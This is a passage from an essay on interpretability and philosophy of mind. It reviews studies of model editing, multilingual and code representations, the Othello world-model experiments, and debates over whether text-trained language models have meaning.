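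In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a successful edit reveals where the model normally keeps a fact. If it did, editing a layer should work best for the facts whose answers depend most on that layer. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and this dependence was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the restoration experiment's results raised this only to 94.8%.

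An edit can therefore create a shared cause where the model had none. Such an edit still shows that later layers can use a single inserted vector to answer many differently worded prompts, as they would have to do with a symbol, but it doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact as a symbol.

### Features shared across languages

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because it replaces nearly every word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". Some features were active in all three languages, mostly in the middle layers, while features specific to one language tended to be near the input and output. The researchers then replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, or the feature for "small" with one for "hot", and the answers changed accordingly in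 each language. Replacing the language-specific features changed the language of the answer.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They too found highly similar features across languages, with separate mechanisms for producing words in each. The pattern may extend beyond natural languages. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) describes a study of arithmetic in which models used some of the same neurons for symbols, words and Python code, and copying activations between formats corrected some mistakes.

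A feature that responds to both "small" and "petit" can't be a detector for one particular string of letters. If it also affects later layers in the same way in both languages, it meets Davies's condition of causal systematicity. The experiments that replaced features support this for a few simple concepts. They don't show how much of the model's processing is independent of language, since the features researchers extract account for only part of that processing.

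### One computation in ten programming languages

Code makes meaning easier to test, because researchers can run a program to find out what it does. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked models to write functions, such as one that sums the digits of a number, in languages as different as Python and Haskell.

The researchers needed a place where a model's internal states represent the task after it has read the description. Each prompt described a task and ended with a fixed instruction about formatting. Once the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the description, so it had to work from its states at the formatting instruction. They tested 26 models on 31 tasks in each of ten languages, and the models best at programming could still solve many of the tasks.

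They then tried to change one task into another. To turn a request for the sum of the digits in Java into a request for their product, they calculated how the states for these tasks differed in other languages and added the average difference to the Java state:

Δ = average over other languages of [Z(product) − Z(sum)]

Z′ = Z(sum in Java) + Δ

Here Z is the model's state at the formatting instruction. An edit counted as a success if the resulting program passed six tests. In two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and the recurrent model RWKV-7, edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the same language. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect. The researchers could also start with a prompt that named neither a function nor a language, then add one edit for the function and another for the language.

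A weakness of this experiment as a test of meaning is that the English description of a function was the same whichever programming language the prompt requested, so the edit might have carried something about the description's wording. Another experiment avoided this problem by using no description. The researchers showed a model one program, copied the resulting state into a prompt without the program, and requested the function in a different language. This worked in 93–100% of cases, depending on the model, and never without the copied state. These figures include only cases where the model had already succeeded without rereading the program, which ranged from 177 out of 360 for Qwen to 307 for RWKV-7.

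To check whether the copied state still contained the program's text, the researchers requested the function in the same language as the example. With the example in view, the larger Gemma model reproduced it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. Working from the copied state, it wrote a correct program in 32 cases, and none was identical to the example. But RWKV-7 reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases from the copied state. Its state had kept the wording as well as the function, so success across languages doesn't show that a state has discarded the wording.

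The states were also less exact than a programmer's definition. One invented function added 1 to each digit before summing, so that 275 gives 3 + 8 + 6 = 17. When the researchers averaged the larger Gemma model's states for this function over several example languages, the average kept the familiar summing but lost the unusual step of adding 1, so the model wrote a plain digit sum, which gives 14, in all ten target languages.

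States sometimes also carried traces of their source language. The researchers added a state for "use iteration" from a Haskell prompt to a Java prompt. The model wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell's than the loop it wrote when asked directly for iteration in Java. A state for a programming strategy therefore depends partly on the language it came from, much as Smolensky's pattern for coffee includes some features of the porcelain cup.

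### Why such a state still acts through its activations

These results are compatible with the view that only form affects processing, even though the states follow what a program does better than how it looks. An internal state has its own form, its pattern of activations, which is distinct from the wording of the input. "Small" and "petit" look different, yet both can produce a high value along the same direction inside the model. The next layer multiplies that value by its weights, and would do the same with an identical value from any other source. When Christensen and colleagues added Δ to a state, they changed only its activations, and this was enough to change the program.

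The evidence therefore fits the view that training gives networks their own formal symbols. Such symbols would be useful because their inner form corresponded to meaning more closely than wording does. Pylyshyn required this match between physical and semantic properties, and an engineer built it into the adder.

Someone who thinks that meaning has its own effects could reply that only the shared function explains why a state from a Haskell program works in a Java prompt. The shared function explains well why training produced a common state. But once that state exists, the contexts also share a formal property, because the same Δ has the same effect in each.

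### Grammar that shifts a political judgement

Wording can also make a difference where it should not. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with each of 239 policy statements from websites that help people decide how to vote. They then rewrote the statements without changing the policy. One original said that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The rewrites put it in the passive, began with "It is the vaccination certificate that" or "What the organizers of events should be able to request is", or replaced "request" with "make a request for".

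The table gives the typical difference, in points on the scale, between the answers to two versions of a statement, calculated from the variances the researchers report. The last row gives the same figure for two unrelated statements.

| Change | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "It is … that" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "What … is" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
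| "Make a request" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A different policy | 2.1–2.3 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.0 |

Policy had a larger effect than grammar in every model, but in several cases the effect of grammar was more than half that of policy. Most of the effects of grammar were larger than the random variation between repeated answers. The larger models were steadier, partly because they gave more neutral answers.

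Some of this is a response to meaning. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they should not be able to request other things, and a person might reasonably agree with it less. Putting a statement in the passive changes the meaning less, but it still shifted the smallest Gemma model's answers by about a point. The models were also not sensitive enough to changes in meaning, since they did not consistently reverse their answers when the researchers negated a statement.

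Huang and colleagues then patched states from the original statement into the run on its rewrite. Replacing the output of a middle or late layer at the end of the prompt restored much of the original answer. This is only weak evidence about where wording affects the model, because a late state at that position may already contain the answer. The behavioural result is more informative, because the passive would have made no difference if the model had one symbol for each policy and computed its answer from that symbol alone. Either the two versions produce different states for the policy, or something else about the sentence also affects the answer.

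### Content that intrudes on an inference

A formal rule of inference should apply regardless of subject matter. If birds have some property, the same rule lets us conclude that robins and penguins have it, because both are birds. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) tested whether models follow this rule or rely on how similar two things are. The models answered questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. Because the word is invented, the models could not use prior information about the property.

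For each category, half of the questions were about members and half about non-members, and each half included things similar and dissimilar to the category. A non-member can be more similar to a category than a member is. On a measure derived from people's judgements, for example, bees and gazelles are closer to birds in general than penguins are. When the researchers used this measure to choose the questions, four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave the answer that the rule requires in 79–85% of cases. The probability the models gave to "Yes" also rose with similarity (correlations between 0.59 and 0.68).

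The researchers then looked inside the models for a variable that records whether the second thing is a kind of the first. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that carry this variable, and swapped them between questions. For example, a swap from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer to "Yes". These are the percentages of swaps that had the predicted effect:

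| Model | Balanced set of questions | Questions where similarity misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 67 |

The researchers trained the swaps on balanced questions, so the training did not favor similarity over membership. They conclude that similarity and membership are entangled in the states that control the inference. The size of the effect depends on the measure of similarity. With a measure based on word use, the scores fell by only 3 to 5 points.

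People also show such content effects. For example, they are more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds.

This is a different problem from the passive for the view that networks acquire formal symbols. Birds and bees are similar in meaning, not wording, so the models' states follow meaning here. But the states also reflect similarity, which the rule doesn't need. The models seem to have a graded state that both membership and similarity affect, rather than a sign for "is a kind of" as clean as the "&" in a logical rule.

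### An abstract grammatical feature with graded effects

Content can also affect how a model handles grammar. In "I know what she smiled at", "what" stands for the missing object of "smiled at". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. English speakers usually reject a gap in only one of two phrases joined by "and", as in "I know what she hates art and loves". Yet they accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which also has a gap in only one of the joined phrases.

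Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared people's ratings of 33 such constructions with the behaviour of 25 language models. They measured how strongly a model expected a gap from its surprisal S, which is high for improbable words:

score = [S(object | what) − S(object | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)]

After "I know what she looked down and saw", an object such as "it" is surprising and a full stop is not, so the score is high. The scores correlated with people's ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80.

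Researchers used distributed alignment search on three small models, with simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got". They found directions in the models' activations that controlled whether a model predicted a gap. Swapping activations along these directions also worked in sentences such as "I saw what she went back and got", and worked better the more the model accepted a gap there. The models therefore have an abstract internal state for an unfilled gap, which has a causal effect across sentences with different verbs and structures. This state represents the structure of the sentence rather than the meaning of its verbs, and is the best candidate for a formal symbol among the cases about grammar.

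This mechanism is blocked to different degrees in different sentences. The researchers found further directions that could make a model treat an unacceptable gap as acceptable. Along these directions, phrases of intermediate acceptability fell between the clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable ones, although the researchers had used only clear cases to find the directions.

Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 short passages from books through GPT-2 to see what one such direction responds to. At the acceptable end, "and" tended to join steps in one event, as in "crept up and stolen". At the other end, it joined items in a list, as in "meat and bread". They present this reading as a hypothesis, since the direction may partly reflect something simpler, such as whether the first verb takes an object. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-2 has something like the "bank₁" and "bank₂" that Fodor was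 willing to accept, except that its two forms of "and" are the ends of a continuous scale.

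## Whether internal features concern text or the world

One reading of GPT-2's direction for "and" concerns events in the world, and the other concerns a verb's object, which is part of a sentence. Pushing the activations along that direction would change the predictions in the same way on either reading, so doing this can't show which is right. The same problem arises for any state that affects a network's output. A state that makes a model answer "Paris" could be about the city, or about which words usually follow "Eiffel Tower". It could also represent nothing, just as a gear can move the hands of a clock without representing anything.

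### Function and the possibility of error

Many theories of representation therefore require a state to have a function, in addition to carrying information and being used. The function sets a standard that the state can fail to meet. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong, as when it sticks at 20 degrees on a freezing day.

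Millière and Buckner give the example of a signal in a frog's brain that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the signal were about whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. If evolution kept the signal because it helped frogs catch flies, the signal is about flies, and it is wrong when a bee causes it. In a neural network, training can take the place of evolution by keeping the states that help with a task. A designer can also assign a function, as with the voltages in Block's adder.

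Millière and Buckner describe a test for error of this kind. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are".

1. Use a probe to check whether the internal state for the subject's number reads "plural".
2. If it does, shift the state towards "singular" and leave other information alone.
3. See whether the model now prefers "is".

If it does, that is some evidence that the model chose the wrong verb because the state encoded the subject's number incorrectly. If the probe had read "singular" at the first step, the error would have come from later processing.

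The test assumes that researchers already know what the state is supposed to track. Suppose its function were to register the grammatical number of the nearest noun. The state would then be right about "cabinets", and the model's mistake would be to rely on it, yet all three steps could give the same results. Millière and Buckner accept this and offer the test only for use after a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness. *Representation in large language models* leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. That is a reasonable objection to using error as a sign of representation, but without some standard of correctness, researchers can't determine whether the state is about the subject or the nearest noun.

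### A network that learned Othello

Even a successful test for grammatical number would concern only sentences. Much of the evidence that networks can represent a world beyond their text comes from the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and the other with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

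Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" with a legal move. The model was given no rules or picture of the board, and the squares were represented by 60 arbitrary tokens. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's error in its best layer.

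| Training | Illegal moves (%) | Linear probe errors (%) | Non-linear probe errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Memorising games cannot explain the low error rate. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

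They also changed the activations until the probe read a different disc on one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

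The linear probes did badly because they were trained on the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction could stand for black throughout a game. Adding the new directions to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method had.

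These results leave open whether the network has one coherent model of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, so the network seems to have more than one way to find a legal move. Millière and Buckner cite later research suggesting that the network works out the board from a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. They also see no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves internally.

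Training data matters too. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), the Othello model trained on random games still played almost perfectly after researchers forced it into detours, whereas the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The basic finding is not limited to one architecture, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

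### Whether the states are about a board

The list of moves determines every position in Othello, so a state that tracks the owner of a disc also tracks a complicated property of the list. A program generated the random games, so there were no discs, just as there were no blocks in Winograd's program. At most, the states are about an abstract position that the rules define. They still differ from a record of which moves tend to follow which, because the edited network chose correct moves for boards that no list of moves can produce.

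In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the rules and the names of the squares separately. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board. They trained a network on both this variant and ordinary Othello. Directions that a probe had learned from one game worked almost as well for editing the board in the other.

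A second network learned ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names. The directions for the two boards were no more alike than random ones (a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical). Rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a random set. A single rotation of the activations also let the network use states from one version to make nearly perfect predictions for the other.

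Chawla and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is abstract and not tied to surface form. The network learned the same structure twice but represented it differently in each version, since a state from one worked in the other only after the researchers rotated it. This is weaker sharing than in Claude, where one feature for "small" affected answers in three languages.

### Evidence from larger models

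Language models also have states whose arrangement matches things outside text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark in which Llama 2 encoded geographical space and calendar time linearly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe an experiment in which GPT-3, given a few colour words and their numerical computer codes, could supply suitable codes for other colour words.

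Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that such a match does not establish what the states are about, because structural matches are easy to find. For example, rotating a compass by 90 degrees preserves the relations among its four points. If a network's states mirror only these relations, the same state could stand for north or east equally well, so something else has to connect a particular state to north.

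A model may also encode a structure without being able to make much use of it. For example, if a prompt treats "apple" and "bird" as neighbouring places on an invented map, the model's vectors for those words can come to reflect the map's layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open-weight models had difficulty using such information even when their activations encoded it. Frontier reasoning models sometimes used it, but imperfectly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that demonstrations in the prompt can help.

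Good answers do not prove that a language model has a coherent model of the situation. In the 2024 tests that included Othello, language models solved puzzles about seating arrangements, but none scored above 0.60 on a measure of how well they distinguished different situations, where a perfect model would score 1. More direct training can help. *From Word to World* (2025) trained models to predict how text-based environments would change after each action. These models tracked the situation over long sequences, although their reliability depended on how much of the environment's behaviour the training covered.

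*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a different test, in which researchers repeatedly fit a model to small new datasets and examine how it extends each one to new cases. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should tend to extend the data in line with Newton's laws. This would be better evidence than a map read from the model's internal features, because a model can encode a planet's position without having learned the laws that govern its motion.

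### Five positions on meaning in text-trained models

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it applies equally to vectors, since relating vectors to other vectors does not connect any of them to the world. Researchers disagree about whether text-trained models can overcome this problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

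Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its training data contains words but not the things they stand for. They compared it to a superintelligent octopus that intercepts people's messages under the sea and learns to imitate them, without ever encountering what the messages are about. The main weakness of the argument is that Bender and Koller infer what the trained network can do from what its training data contains. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer, from the fact that a model was trained to predict words, that it only predicts words. Søgaard (2025) adds in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that the argument relies on Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and treats that premise as an empirical claim that could be false.

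Coelho Mollo and Millière also question whether a lack of cameras or a body is the real obstacle to meaning. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict these recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but still only recordings. If indirect contact with the world prevents a language model from having meaning, it prevents this network from having it too.

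Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes a more cautious case against semantic understanding in language models. On this account, a system has semantic understanding only if the contents of its states causally explain how it works. Meaning need not itself cause anything, and Titus allows that only formal properties may do so. The case rests on comparing explanations, and Titus thinks that statistics about where words occur explain the success of language models better than meaning does. People place words according to what the words mean, so a model that reproduces those placements will seem to understand them.

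Statistics and meaning may be compatible explanations, because a network can learn to predict text by tracking what the text describes. The Othello network was trained only on sequences of moves, yet the board explains its choices even in impossible positions, where there are no statistics to copy. Titus agrees that causal abstraction could in principle provide evidence of meaning, but finds an analysis of BERT unconvincing. The later experiments with translation and code are better evidence, although they show that models respond to sameness of meaning, not that they connect words with things.

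Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning requires a connection to things in the world. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although none exist. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that text is full of evidence about these roles. Whether a model has meanings therefore depends on how its internal states relate to one another, not on its training data or objective. This view fits logical words especially well. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations may be all there is to the meaning of "and", so a state that played the right part in inferences could be all a network needs to represent that meaning.

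The view is less convincing for words such as "north", as the compass shows. Many sets of things can stand in the same relations, so the relations alone do not determine which set a concept is about. Block, who developed an influential version of the view, included links to perception and action in a concept's role. A text-only model has neither kind of link in any straightforward sense.

Another possibility is that models inherit reference from people. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, build on Saul Kripke's theory of names. People can refer to the mathematician Peano even if most of what they believe about him is false, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano himself. The text that models learn from has this kind of history, which may be enough for their words to refer too.

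Kripke, however, required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers reply that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since the model is built to continue existing patterns of use. Others drop the requirement. But the easier it is to inherit reference, the less we can infer from it about a network's internal states. A program that picked names at random from an encyclopedia might produce words that refer to Peano without having any state that represents him.

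Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can have functions concerning the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have told them, and training text could connect a model to uranium in the same indirect way. Predicting the next word gives a state only a function concerning text. Further training on human feedback can add a function concerning the world, because people rank answers partly by whether they are true. A model that often gets facts wrong could still have this function. Similarly, prey animals' alarm states represent predators even though the animals often react to predators that are not there, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

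Søgaard objects that the account could treat identical networks differently. Suppose one of two copies goes through training on feedback, but already performs so well that its weights do not change. Under the account, only that copy would have states that refer to the world. A defender can accept this, since biological functions also depend on history. A more practical problem is that people rank answers by what they believe and like, so feedback could select states for winning approval instead of for accuracy. The two would differ whenever the people were wrong.

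These positions can be combined. Søgaard favours a view in which structure fixes the meaning of colour words and a chain of use fixes the reference of names. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey five conditions from different theories (information, causal effect, sensible reasoning, matching structure and a history of selection) and argue that language models meet all of them. Their evidence comes from several systems, though, including the Othello network. The argument would be more convincing if a single state in one language model met every condition.

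### From features to propositions

Knowing that one feature is about earthquakes and another is about cities does not tell researchers what the model takes to be true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

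Besides listing features, researchers have to find out how concepts combine, since "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. They also have to identify the system's attitude toward what it represents. A system that represents an earthquake in a city might believe that one has happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Fodor similarly distinguished believing that Marvin is melancholy from hoping that he is.

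An experiment could distinguish these attitudes by their effects. If a robot is on its way to a shop, strengthening its belief that the shop is shut should make it turn back, while giving it the goal that the shop be shut should make it try to close the shop. If the features for "shop" and "shut" are the same in both cases, the difference would have to be in how later processing uses them. A log of activations would also miss standing beliefs, which Chalmers, like Egan, locates in a network's weights.

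Chalmers does not assume that AI systems have minds. The proposal covers "generalized" attitudes, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. It takes up a question the philosopher David Lewis asked in 1974, which was how someone who knew all the physical facts about a person called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Interpretability researchers are nearly in that position, since they can record every weight and activation, but they have no agreed way to get from those numbers to attitudes.

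A probe meant to find a model's beliefs may instead detect a property of the text. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Levinstein and Herrmann of probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. But a sentence can share much of its wording with a true one and still say something false about the world, as "Paris is not in France" does.
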